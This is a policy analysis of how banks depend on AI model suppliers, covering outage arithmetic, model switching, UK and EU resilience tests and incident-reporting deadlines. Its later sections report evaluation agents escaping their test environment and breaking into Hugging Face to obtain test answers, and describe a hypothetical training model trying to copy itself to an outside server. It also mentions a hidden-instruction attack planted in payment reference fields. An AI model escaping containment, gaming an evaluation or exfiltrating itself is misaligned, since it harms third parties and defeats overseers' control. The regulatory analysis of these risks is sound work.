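For more sensitive work, the harder task is making the new model behave acceptably. Banks write detailed instructions, called prompts, to accompany each request, and refine them by trial and error for a particular model. Another model may follow the same prompts incorrectly, format its answers in a way the bank's software cannot process, or refuse a request that the old one accepted. The bank must then validate the new model by testing it on past cases with known correct answers.

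Suppose a bank processes a million payments a day. Its current model flags 0.2% of them as suspicious, which gives investigators 2,000 cases a day, and they can handle 2,400. The replacement model catches fraud equally well but raises more false alarms, flagging 0.5% of payments. Investigators now receive 5,000 cases a day, 2,600 more than they can handle. After a week, more than 18,000 payments are waiting, and customers cannot pay their bills even though the model and the cloud are both working.

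The bank could avoid most of this by testing a second model beforehand and setting a separate threshold for it. But this preparation goes out of date. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, where the Bank of England and the FCA discuss AI with industry, pointed out that suppliers often change their products at short notice and that firms have limited control over this. Members saw such changes as a possible source of correlated risk. A backup that passed its tests in January may behave differently in June, so the bank has to keep testing it even while it is not in use.

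Switching may also become harder as banks build models into agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps with little human direction. Some participants expected this at roundtables the Bank of England held with firms (Financial Institutions News, *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). An assistant that drafts a letter produces one piece of text for someone to check, but an agent that investigates a disputed payment may search several databases, choose which tool to use next and update the customer's file. A new model that writes equally good letters could still choose the wrong tool partway through an investigation, so the bank has to test the whole sequence.

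Even if every bank prepared perfectly, they might not all be able to switch at once. Suppose three developers handle 50, 30 and 20 million requests an hour, and each could take on 20% more. If the largest fails, its customers need capacity for 50 million requests an hour, but the other two can add only 10 million. Banks would compete for that capacity with hospitals, retailers and everyone else who had used the failed model. The AI Consortium's members noted that the concentrated supply of computing and specialist expertise could limit how firms respond when a widely used AI service is disrupted. A bank can reserve capacity with a second developer, for example through OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity, but it then pays for capacity it may not use.

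Replacing a model is therefore usually quicker than replacing a cloud, and may be trivial for low-risk tasks. But a bank that has not prepared could still need weeks to replace a model that approves payments, which is a reason to give little weight to a developer's claim that customers can leave by changing a few lines of code.

### Two models on one cloud

A bank that keeps two models ready may still depend on one supplier for both. Google Cloud offers its own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude. A bank could use Gemini to screen payments, keep Claude as a backup, and lose access to both if Google Cloud failed.

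Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Assume that each model is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and that the two fail independently. The chance that both are down at any given moment is 0.5% of 0.5%:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about 13 minutes. If both models run on one cloud that is itself down 0.1% of the time, cloud outages alone make both unavailable for nearly 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. With the 13 minutes added, the bank should expect to have neither model for about 9 hours a year, roughly 40 times what it would have estimated from the models alone.

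The same assumptions give the expected loss for other arrangements. The second row assumes that a fault in the model affects every copy.

| Arrangement | Expected time without any model each year |
|---|---|
| One model on one cloud | About 53 hours |
| The same model on two clouds | About 44 hours |
| Two models on one cloud | About 9 hours |
| Two models, each on its own cloud | About 19 minutes |

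On these figures, a second model is well worth having because it saves the bank about 44 hours a year, even if both models run on the same cloud. Adding a second cloud without a second model saves only 9 hours. If the cloud were less reliable, the second cloud would save more than the second model, so a bank should use its own suppliers' records in the calculation.

The 19 minutes in the last row is too low because it was calculated as if the bank switched instantly and failures were independent. If each model's 44 hours of downtime were spread over 20 outages and the bank needed half an hour to switch each time, it would lose another 10 hours a year. Customers who leave a failed model may also overload the one they turn to. If the second model failed during one in ten of the first one's outages, the two would be down together for more than 4 hours a year instead of 13 minutes.

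The bank may also not know that two developers share a host such as CoreWeave, because the developers might not tell it which data centres handle its requests. An authority that could question the developers and their hosts would be better able to find the overlap.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) failed in Northern Virginia, where the company has one of its largest groups of data centres. AWS traced the fault to the automated system that manages the network addresses of DynamoDB, one of its databases. The system left an address record empty, so programs could not find the database even though its machines were working. AWS repaired the record in under three hours, but the fault had already spread to other services that used DynamoDB, and full recovery took more than fourteen hours.

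In Britain, the outage disrupted online services for customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which all belong to Lloyds Banking Group. In the United States, it disrupted the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood and the payment app Venmo. The fault in Virginia affected British customers partly because some of AWS's worldwide functions depended on systems there.

For much of that day, customers also struggled to start new virtual servers in the region, so a firm that planned to rent replacements when it needed them might have found none. Firms already running a second version elsewhere were in a much better position, provided that version did not rely on Virginia for something such as checking passwords.

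The outage is good evidence that many financial firms can lose a service at the same time when a supplier they share fails. It lasted fourteen hours, which is more downtime than a 0.1% limit allows in a year. The evidence that the financial system was in danger is weaker. Most of the visible trouble was with websites and apps, services returned within a day, and the outage did not bring down the UK's main payment systems. A similar failure on a day of market panic, when customers were rushing to move their money, could have done far more harm.

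Moving to Google Cloud would have made little sense for Lloyds during a fourteen-hour outage, because the move would have taken far longer than the repair. For short failures, a bank needs a standby system that is already running. Being able to switch suppliers matters when the current one may never restore service, or when nobody can tell the bank how long the outage will last.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

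That second kind of failure happened to Anthropic eight months later. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models under export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, as Lawfare (2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

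The models were unavailable for 19 days because of a legal order, not a technical failure. That was about 50 times as long as the 9 hours in the shared-cloud example. More computing capacity at Anthropic or a second cloud would not have restored access, because the order applied to the models wherever they ran.

A legal cut-off is also harder to plan around than a fault. Engineers repairing a database can usually estimate when it will be back, and the supplier wants to finish as soon as possible. On 12 June a bank could not know whether the order would last a day or a year. Waiting risked a long gap in service, but a bank that rebuilt its systems around another model might finish just as the first one returned.

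The actual harm to finance was probably small. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, its strongest model for general use, only three days before the order, so few banks could have moved essential work onto it by then. A bank that had started could return fairly easily to an older Claude model. Cyber defence was the most likely exception. Beau considers such models increasingly indispensable for it, and an older model might miss weaknesses in a bank's software.

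Suppliers may also switch off a working service. UK Finance warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, as an actual compromise could. If a developer found that attackers had tampered with its model, shutting it down could be the responsible decision, but banks would still have to manage without it.

The right backup therefore depends on the cause of the failure. The table assumes that the bank has already validated each alternative.

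| What goes wrong | Same model on a second cloud | Rival developer's model on the same cloud | Open-weight model on separate servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud fails | Works | Fails too | Works |
| The developer releases a faulty version | Fails too, unless the second cloud still has the old version | Works | Works |
| The developer runs short of computing | Helps only if the second cloud has room | Works if the rival has room | Works, up to the capacity the bank has rented |
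| A government orders one developer's model off the market | Fails too | Works, unless the order extends to the rival | Works if the bank already has a copy and may lawfully use it |

Banks in London or Frankfurt cannot remove the risk in the last row through private contracts, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American and one government could restrict all three. According to Lawfare, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. A second American developer therefore protects a bank better against a power cut than against US government restrictions. An open-weight model that the bank already holds is safer from such restrictions, though it may be less capable, and the bank would need enough servers and staff to run it.

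Designating Anthropic as a critical third party would not have kept its models available in June, because the UK Treasury has no power to overrule the US Commerce Department. UK regulators could still have asked the company beforehand which services a foreign order might stop, how much warning customers would get, and whether older versions would remain available. They could also have used the answers to test banks' plans for a cut-off with no known end date. If regulators had only the banks' own reports, they might learn that each bank had named a backup but not that many had named the same one.

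## Whether resilience tests work for AI models

The UK and EU regimes both provide for testing because naming a backup is easier than proving that it works. The tests suit data centre outages but are less well suited to AI models, because a model can answer every request on time while its answers get worse.

### The UK's tests and their deadlines

In the UK, a designated supplier starts by mapping the people, buildings, technology and outside companies that deliver each systemic service, and how they depend on one another. It also sets a maximum tolerable level of disruption, such as four hours without service, beyond which it judges the risk to the financial system would be unacceptable. The supplier then tests whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios, and rehearses its emergency plan, the "incident management playbook", with a sample of its customers. It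 gives the regulators a self-assessment of how well it meets all these duties.

The deadlines below come from the binding rules in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024) and from the regulators' joint guidance in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024).

| Duty | First due after designation | Date for the first four cloud companies | How often afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
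| Self-assessment | 3 months (interim version) | About 13 October 2026 | Every year |
| Map of each systemic service | 12 months | About 13 July 2027 | At least yearly, and after significant changes |
| Scenario tests | 12 months | About 13 July 2027 | At least yearly |
| Playbook exercise with customers | 12 months | About 13 July 2027 | At least every two years |

The four companies should therefore have sent their interim self-assessments to the regulators already. They don't have to show these to customers, who will receive test results, the disruption limits and redacted versions of the later annual self-assessments. Unless a company tests early, there will be little evidence before mid-2027 of how the UK tests work in practice.

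The supplier chooses its own scenarios, but the regulators can ask it to test others. It should regularly include the failure of a subcontractor, the loss or corruption of data, a power failure, and problems during a major update. In each case the supplier must assume the disruption has happened, so it cannot pass by arguing that the event is unlikely.

Banks don't have to join the playbook exercise, although the regulators say it needs enough of them to be effective. Where appropriate, a cloud company should also involve the outside companies its service depends on, so Anthropic might take part in an exercise run by Amazon Web Services without being designated itself.

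These tests apply only to systemic services. Angus McFadyen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*, expects these to be only some of the services that many firms buy from a designated company. A bank that rents servers and uses Gemini through Google Cloud could receive test results for the servers and none for the model. Gemini might still appear on the map if Google used it to run the hosting, since the joint guidance lists AI models among the resources a supplier may need to record.

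### What the EU overseer can examine

The lead overseer gives each critical supplier a yearly plan of what the overseer intends to examine, but DORA sets no comparable timetable of tests for suppliers. Article 33 lets the overseer assess the security, availability, continuity and quality of the supplier's services, the supplier's recovery plans, testing and audits, and how easily customers can move their data and applications elsewhere. Because the assessment covers quality, the overseer has grounds to ask about a model's errors, but DORA sets no limit on those errors.

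DORA also reaches suppliers through tests of their customers. Authorities select important financial firms, which must then undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. The testers study how real attackers operate, then try to break into the firm's live systems. If the test covers a critical function that runs on a supplier's systems, the firm must ensure the supplier takes part, and its contract must require the supplier to cooperate. The firm remains responsible for the test.

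A cloud company with hundreds of bank customers could face many such tests. DORA allows pooled tests when a separate test could harm the supplier's other customers or expose their data. The supplier hires an outside tester, several financial firms take part, and one of them directs the work. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describes the UK's own scheme for testing financial firms in this way.

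Penetration testers could find some weaknesses in a model. For example, they might hide an instruction in a payment's reference field telling the bank's fraud model to treat the payment as safe. But because they look for openings that an attacker could use, they might not notice if the developer released a new version that was worse at spotting fraud.

### Outages, lost data and recovery times

Resilience tests work best when everyone agrees on what counts as success. Suppose a cloud company shuts down one site in a drill and moves a bank's payment records to another. Engineers can time the outage and compare the restored records with the originals. If the company copies the records every 15 minutes, the bank can lose up to 15 minutes of payment records. An independent tester who repeated the drill should get much the same result.

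The UK guidance also expects suppliers to account for peak demand, including by checking whether a backup site could handle a sudden surge. The AWS outage of October 2025, when customers struggled to start new servers, shows why this check is valuable. It matters for model services too, because a second data centre cannot replace the first if it lacks the chips to answer every bank's requests.

These tests could therefore show a good deal about whether an AI developer can keep its model running, but much less about whether the model still does what its customers bought it to do.

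### When the model stays available but changes

The UK definition of disruption is broad enough to cover a model that starts to miss more fraud. Besides outages, the Prudential Regulation Authority includes a partial loss of quality and a service "not performing as intended". However, suppliers may not have to set a limit for that kind of disruption. Their disruption limit should include at least one measure of time, but under the joint guidance they need only consider other measures "if appropriate". A developer could set a limit of four hours without service, meet it every year, and never set one for wrong answers.

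If the model service is systemic, the supplier must assess, test and approve a new version before releasing it. The regulators also expect the supplier to warn customers, plan how to reverse the change, and monitor it after release. But the supplier decides what to test. It may correctly find that the new version is better at mathematics and programming, and still not know that it is worse at screening one bank's payments.

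A customer cannot go back to the old version of a model once the developer has retired it. UK rules require a supplier to prepare for the orderly end of a systemic service for any reason, including a legal order like the one that removed Anthropic's models in June 2026. Whether this helps depends on how the regulators define the service. If they define it as access to the developer's models in general, retiring one version changes the service without ending it, so the duty may not apply even when a bank has built its fraud checks around that version.

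Safeguards can also change what a customer receives. Suppose a bank's security team uses a model to look for flaws in the bank's software. The developer adds a filter against hacking, which misclassifies some of the team's requests as attack preparations and sends them to a weaker model. Every request still gets a reply, so uptime is 100%, but the weaker model misses flaws that the stronger one would have found. The team may not realise this unless the developer labels each reply with the model that produced it.

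Errors that many banks share are harder still to detect. If 40 banks use the same model and each misses 6% of fraud, which is within its own limit, all 40 could pass their separate tests. But if they all miss the same type of scam, criminals who discover the weakness at one bank can exploit it at the other 39. To find the weakness, an authority would have to compare which frauds each bank missed as well as how many.

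Regulators have begun to distinguish these problems from outages. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026) describes one case in which an outside AI service stops and another in which an unchanged fraud model gradually becomes less effective as criminals change their methods. It suggests agreed service levels and manual fallbacks for the outage. For the decline, it suggests counting missed fraud and false alarms, recording model versions, and adding human review when performance drops. The error counts would also expose a bad model update.

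The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, consulted on AI practices in June 2026, according to CMS's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company told the board that its report already addressed declining performance and "unexpected provider changes" (AIUC's *Response to Consultation*). The risk is familiar, but neither the Jersey guidance nor the UK rules require suppliers to pass an accuracy test.

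### A test for a fraud-screening model

Here is how a bank might design one. All the numbers are illustrative.

The bank collects 1,000 past payments known to be fraudulent and 50,000 known to be genuine. It deliberately includes a high proportion of fraud because, if one payment in 1,000 is normally fraudulent, a random sample of 51,000 would contain only about 51 frauds, too few to judge a model by.

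Before the developer replaces the model, the bank sets limits for outages and for errors. It runs all 51,000 payments through the old version and then through the new one, with the same prompts and settings. The changeover interrupts the service for 20 minutes.

| Measure | Limit | Old version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest interruption | 2 hours | 9 minutes | 20 minutes | Pass |
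| Uptime over 30 days | At least 99.9% | 99.98% | 99.95% | Pass |
| Genuine payments wrongly flagged | 0.15% | 0.10% (50) | 0.08% (40) | Pass |
| Fraudulent payments missed | 8% | 6% (60) | 11% (110) | Fail |

The new version would have passed a test of uptime alone. It might also have passed a test of overall accuracy, which fell only from 99.78% to 99.71% because genuine payments greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. The bank has to measure errors on genuine and fraudulent payments separately.

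It also needs to know whether the result could be chance. The standard error of the new version's miss rate is:

√(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0099

That is about one percentage point, so the true rate probably lies between 9% and 13%, above the 8% limit. With only 100 frauds in the test, the range would run from about 5% to 17%, so the bank could not tell whether the model had passed.

Suppose the bank skipped the test and used the new version on a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent. It would miss 110 frauds a day instead of 60. Its investigators would also receive about 250 fewer alerts, which could look like an improvement. At £400 a fraud, the extra losses would come to £20,000 a day. If customers' complaints took 30 days to reveal the problem, the bank and its customers would have lost an extra £600,000. Across 40 similar banks, the extra losses would total £24 million.

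The bank's limits could fit into the existing UK framework if the supplier measured how long its service was outside them. A supplier might commit to never letting a service miss more than 8% of fraud for longer than four hours. This limit would be measured in time, in line with the guidance, but it would cover bad answers as well as failures to answer. A fault that went unnoticed for a month would exceed the four-hour limit.

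The supplier of a specialist fraud-detection service could reasonably accept a limit on its error rate. The developer of a general-purpose model could not set one error rate for every use, because one customer might be detecting fraud while another translates contracts. It could instead promise to give notice of changes, keep the old version available while banks tested the new one, and restore it within a fixed time if they found a serious fault. Regulators could check those promises in a playbook exercise by giving the participating banks a deliberately weakened version on a separate system, then timing how long they took to notice and switch back.

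The bank should keep its test cases private, because they contain confidential data and because a developer that trained a model on them would make the test worthless. It should keep one set fixed so that it can tell whether the model has changed. Those cases become outdated as criminals change their methods, so the bank also needs a second, regularly updated set to check whether the model still catches current fraud.

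Banks already use some of these controls. UK Finance's *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence on AI* (2025) lists annual validation and "change control for model updates" among them. Annual validation is too infrequent if a developer updates its model every few months. The bank then has to test whenever the model changes, and it can do that only if it knows about the change.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* calls for repeated evaluations of released models and for system operators to tell end users about planned updates, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). The code is voluntary, and it defines a system operator as an organisation that deploys a model within its own infrastructure. That could mean a bank, which cannot warn its staff about an update that the developer has not mentioned.

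### What finance has built for AI

The industry's own preparations have focused on security. According to UK Finance's *AI baseline guidance review*, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) set up its AI Taskforce in 2024 because rapid adoption of generative AI had raised concerns about risks to the whole sector. The taskforce first reviewed existing guidance. In October 2025 it published its shared responsibility model for AI security, which Breeden later cited.

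Cloud companies have long divided responsibility for security with their customers. The cloud company might protect the building and the machines, while a bank that uses them decides which of its staff may log in. The division is less clear for an AI model, because the output depends on both the developer's model and the bank's prompts. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which covers all industries, includes a worked example on responsibility for prompts. If a new version of the model fails to follow instructions that the old one followed, the developer could blame the prompts and the bank could blame the update. An agreement that covers only security might not settle the dispute, because there was no attack.

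CMORG's two AI scenarios are also about attacks, in both cases by people using new AI technologies. A bank that rehearses them tests its defences against other people's AI, but learns little about what would happen if its own supplier's model began to fail. An earlier exercise by FS-ISAC, a network through which financial firms share information about threats, had a similar focus. UK Finance says security staff from many institutions practised defending against a deepfake meant to spread lies or cause panic in the markets.

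Frontier models made this concern more urgent in 2026. CMORG discussed Anthropic's Mythos in April, and the Bank of England and other representatives then said the sector was prepared, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In its June guidance, CMORG warned that some models were shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack (Financial Institutions News, *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*, 2026). Firms may have to fix flaws in days instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

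As the sector gets better at responding to attackers, it makes repairs faster and has less time to check each change, so it has a greater need for quick, repeatable tests of its own updates.

FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a collection of risks and controls from an open-source foundation for finance, lists unpredictable model behavior as an obstacle to safe use. The framework can help a bank design its own checks, but it doesn't give the bank the power to make a developer take part in a joint exercise.

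The Bank of England has promised broader tests. The Treasury Committee had recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks. Breeden replied in April that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in "various forms of cyber and operational testing". It was also analysing how AI might affect the economy and financial markets, and working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents that all react in the same way. She did not say whether the operational scenarios would include a faulty or withdrawn model.

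An opportunity to add one may come soon. HSF Kramer notes that the Bank and the PRA intend to consult on technology and cyber resilience before the end of 2026. The regulators can already request particular scenarios for designated suppliers without new rules. If they treated Gemini as a systemic service, they could ask Google Cloud to show how it would detect and reverse a bad update.

### Could safety evaluations count as evidence?

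Frontier developers already test their models before release, sometimes with help from bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators may examine whether a model can carry out a multi-stage cyber attack, help someone make a weapon, or evade its operators' control. A developer might reasonably offer these results to financial regulators to avoid a second round of testing.

These evaluations estimate what harm a model could do, whereas a resilience test measures whether a service keeps doing its customers' work when something breaks or changes. A model with no dangerous abilities could still miss 11% of a bank's fraud, and one that is highly capable of hacking could screen payments almost perfectly.

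Sometimes a change that improves safety makes a service less resilient. Suppose a new filter blocks 99% of harmful hacking requests instead of 90%, but also refuses 3% of legitimate security requests instead of 1%. Evaluators might be right to welcome it, but a bank that sends 2,000 legitimate requests a day would see refusals rise from 20 to 60, and might need another way to check its software. Regulators who relied on the safety result would miss the increase in refusals.

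A pre-release evaluation also describes the model at only one moment, and the developer may later change its filters or how it routes requests. Repeating the evaluation after each change would help, but it would still not include the bank's own prompts and payments.

Some safety results are still useful. If evaluators find that hidden instructions can easily mislead a model, a bank should hesitate to let it approve payments whose reference fields anyone can fill in. An evaluation record can also identify the exact version tested, which helps a bank confirm that it received the same one. The UK regulators could treat this evidence much as they treat audit certificates. According to the Bank of England, certificates tend to confirm that a control exists but may not show how a supplier would cope with a specific disruption.

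The regulators can also ask for such evidence. A designated supplier should share, on request, information it has given to other authorities with an overlapping interest, including those outside finance, as long as those authorities consent where the law requires it. This might include evaluation results that Google had given to the EU's AI Office. The regulators' information powers also cover other companies in a designated supplier's group, so the regulators could ask Google DeepMind about a new version of Gemini, even though the Treasury designated only Google's cloud subsidiary.

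## Who must report an incident, to whom and how fast

When a service fails, UK law requires a designated supplier to report the failure to regulators, while EU law requires the banks that use the supplier to report it. AI laws separately require a model's developer to report incidents, but usually only after serious harm.

### The duties and their deadlines

The table includes the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as the government introduced it in November 2025.

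| Rules | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third party rules | The designated supplier | Serious disruption to a systemic service, or a serious threat to the data and other assets of the firms that use it | Bank of England, PRA, FCA and the affected firms | In phases: a prompt first report, updates as the facts change, and a final report after the incident |
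| DORA | The bank or other financial firm | A "major" incident affecting systems behind critical or important functions | The firm's national authority | First report within 4 hours of classing the incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it; second within 72 hours of the first; final within a month of the second |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators of essential services, cloud companies, data centres and managed service providers | An incident capable of harming the security of network and information systems | The sector's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | First notice within 24 hours of becoming aware; full notice within 72 hours |
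| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed the code | A serious incident, sorted by type of harm | The AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
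| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the DORA deadlines. The four hours run from when the bank classifies the incident as major, not from when the service stops. If a bank notices a failure at 09:00 and classifies it as major at 11:00, its first report is due by 15:00. The 24-hour limit prevents the bank from delaying the report by postponing the classification.

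The UK rules for designated suppliers set a general standard for reporting speed rather than a deadline in hours. HSF Kramer summarises the duty as open and timely communication with the regulators and the firms that rely on the supplier, particularly in a major incident. The UK reporting rules that start in March 2027 will also require financial firms to report operational incidents, so the regulators should then hear about the same failure from both the supplier and the firms.

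Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill lowers the threshold for reporting incidents and shortens the deadlines. According to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, the government broadened the test again in September by requiring companies to consider a wider range of data when they decide whether an incident is reportable.

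The AI Act sets no reporting deadline in days for frontier developers. The code of practice does, but only for companies that signed it, such as OpenAI. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident continues and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's two deadlines are in Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

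In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that would create a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including DORA. This would change where banks send their reports, but not the DORA deadlines above. The package would also postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to assess creditworthiness. Providers of those systems have a reporting duty under Article 73. The European Commission (2025) states in its draft guidance on Article 73 that this duty is separate from frontier developers' duty under Article 55.

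### Harm to customers and harm to the public

Under financial rules, an incident's seriousness depends on how it affects services that customers need. Under DORA, a bank decides whether an incident is major using measures such as downtime, the number of clients affected and the number of countries involved. More than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function counts towards classifying the incident as major, as does an effect on more than 10% of the clients who use the service. The cause makes little difference, so a power cut, a bad software update and a failed AI model can all qualify.

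AI rules ask about the kind of harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's threshold is higher still. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

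A near miss can fall outside all of these rules. Suppose a model in training tries to copy itself to an outside server, and a network filter blocks it. The financial rules don't apply because no bank loses a service. The attempt is probably not a serious incident in the EU because it did no harm. California would require a report only if the attempt also met every part of the deception test. The developer could therefore learn that its model will try to copy itself out, and that a single filter stopped it, without having to report either fact.

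### A ten-hour failure at 40 banks

In this hypothetical example, 40 banks use one developer's model service to screen payments. Of these banks, 25 are in eight EU countries and 15 are in the UK. The UK has designated the developer, and the regulators treat the model as a systemic service. The service stops at 08:00 on a Monday and returns at 18:00. During the outage, the banks hold suspicious-looking payments for staff to check by hand, and many customers' payments arrive late.

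| Hours after the failure | What happens | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model stops answering and the banks notice at once | In the UK, the developer must promptly tell the regulators and the 15 UK banks |
| 2 | Downtime passes DORA's two-hour mark | Nothing yet |
| 3 | The first EU bank classes the incident as major | Its four-hour clock starts |
| 7 | Staff are still checking payments by hand | That bank's first DORA report |
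| 10 | The service returns | An update from the developer to the UK regulators and banks |
| 24 | The banks are clearing the backlog | The first DORA report from the slowest EU bank; a first notice under the UK cyber bill, if it covers the developer |
| 72 | The developer is looking for the cause | A full notice under the cyber bill, on the same condition |
| 79 | | The second DORA report from the bank that first reported at hour 7 |
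| 96 | | The second DORA report from the bank that first reported at hour 24 |
| About a month after each bank's second report | The banks have the developer's explanation | Final DORA reports |

The UK developer submits its final report after it has resolved the incident. The AI laws probably don't require a report. A bank's payment system may well be critical infrastructure, but nobody was hurt, and a disruption that ends the same day is unlikely to count as irreversible.

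In the EU, 25 banks therefore file 75 reports about a fault at the developer, which files none itself. Each bank can describe the symptoms, but only the developer knows the cause. DORA requires a bank's contract to oblige the supplier to help in an incident, so the developer may have to answer the same question 25 times. The European Supervisory Authorities say a supplier can reduce this work by filing a single combined report for all the affected firms, if certain conditions are met. This developer might still have to file with several national authorities because it has customers in eight countries.

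Designation would change incident reporting much more in the UK than in the EU. A supplier designated in the UK must explain the failure to everyone affected, whereas if a developer were on the EU list, its customers would still do the reporting. The lead overseer could demand information from the developer, but would first have to know about the failure. Without UK designation, the UK regulators would also depend on the 15 banks to report it.

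If a model stayed available but missed more fraud, DORA's reporting deadlines would not start running until the banks noticed. An early warning from the developer would therefore help more than a shorter deadline for the banks.

### What banks reported in the first year of DORA

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first annual count of major incidents on 3 June 2026. Financial firms reported 3,383 for 2025, which averages 282 a month, or 0.18 a year for each firm subject to DORA. Banks accounted for more than 60% and payment firms for another 16%. About 29% of incidents, or roughly 980, began with a failure at a third party.

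This share supports closer attention to suppliers, but it is weak evidence about technology companies in particular, because the authorities also count other financial firms and infrastructure operators as third parties. One of the year's largest events was the February failure of TARGET2, the central banks' own payment system, which was down for about ten hours because of a faulty storage component. Another was the April power cut in Spain and Portugal. The report has no category for AI models, so it cannot show how often they fail.

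The total also counts firms' reports rather than separate events. The hypothetical outage above could add as many as 25 reports to the EU total, one for each bank it seriously affected. The authorities note that many small banks share the same systems, so a single failure can produce dozens of related incidents.

The authorities left out about 15% of the incidents notified for 2025 because their final reports had not arrived by 5 February 2026, which suggests the full number was nearer 4,000. Firms in different countries and sectors applied the rules differently. Almost 40% of reports gave no costs. The authorities suspected this was partly a mistake, since staff time spent on an incident should count as a cost.

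Most incidents did little damage. Almost 60% affected no clients or fewer than 1,000, and only 30 incidents disrupted more than a million transactions. But 1,056 incidents affected more than one country, and about 8% of all incidents affected more than ten.

Only 10% of incidents concerned cybersecurity, which the authorities took as a sign that defences were working. The 2025 figures are a useful baseline but a poor guide to future incidents, because they predate the latest frontier models. Ropes & Gray reports that the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, issued a warning about frontier AI in July 2026, after raising its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" within a few months.

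Later reports should include more detail about suppliers. The authorities plan to combine incident reports with the registers of technology contracts to identify failures that began at a designated company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a harder case for the AI rules than an outage. The company was evaluating how well its models could carry out cyber attacks. According to Arnold and Llerena, agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have told them to do this.

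About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and said it was unclear whether the intruders had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. The known financial damage was limited, and no one was physically injured.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first action that Hugging Face later recovered from its records to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The table counts from then to show when each deadline would have expired if the rule had applied and OpenAI had known immediately.

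| Time | What the public learned | Deadline that would have expired |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 (9 July) | Nothing | None |
| Hour 24 (10 July) | Nothing | SB 53, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury; first notice under the UK cyber bill, had it been in force |
| Hour 72 (12 July) | Nothing | Full notice under the cyber bill |
| Hour 120 (14 July) | Nothing | EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
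| Day 7 (16 July) | Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it | None |
| Day 12 (21 July) | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | None |
| Day 15 (24 July) | | EU code, for serious harm to property or rights; SB 53, for other critical safety incidents |

The clocks start when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI missed a deadline. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. But the outside investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local in September that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question.

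The UK financial rules for suppliers do not cover internal tests, and OpenAI was not a designated supplier anyway. Under DORA, a bank would have had to report the attack only if it seriously affected one of the bank's critical functions, for example because that function depended on something hosted at Hugging Face.

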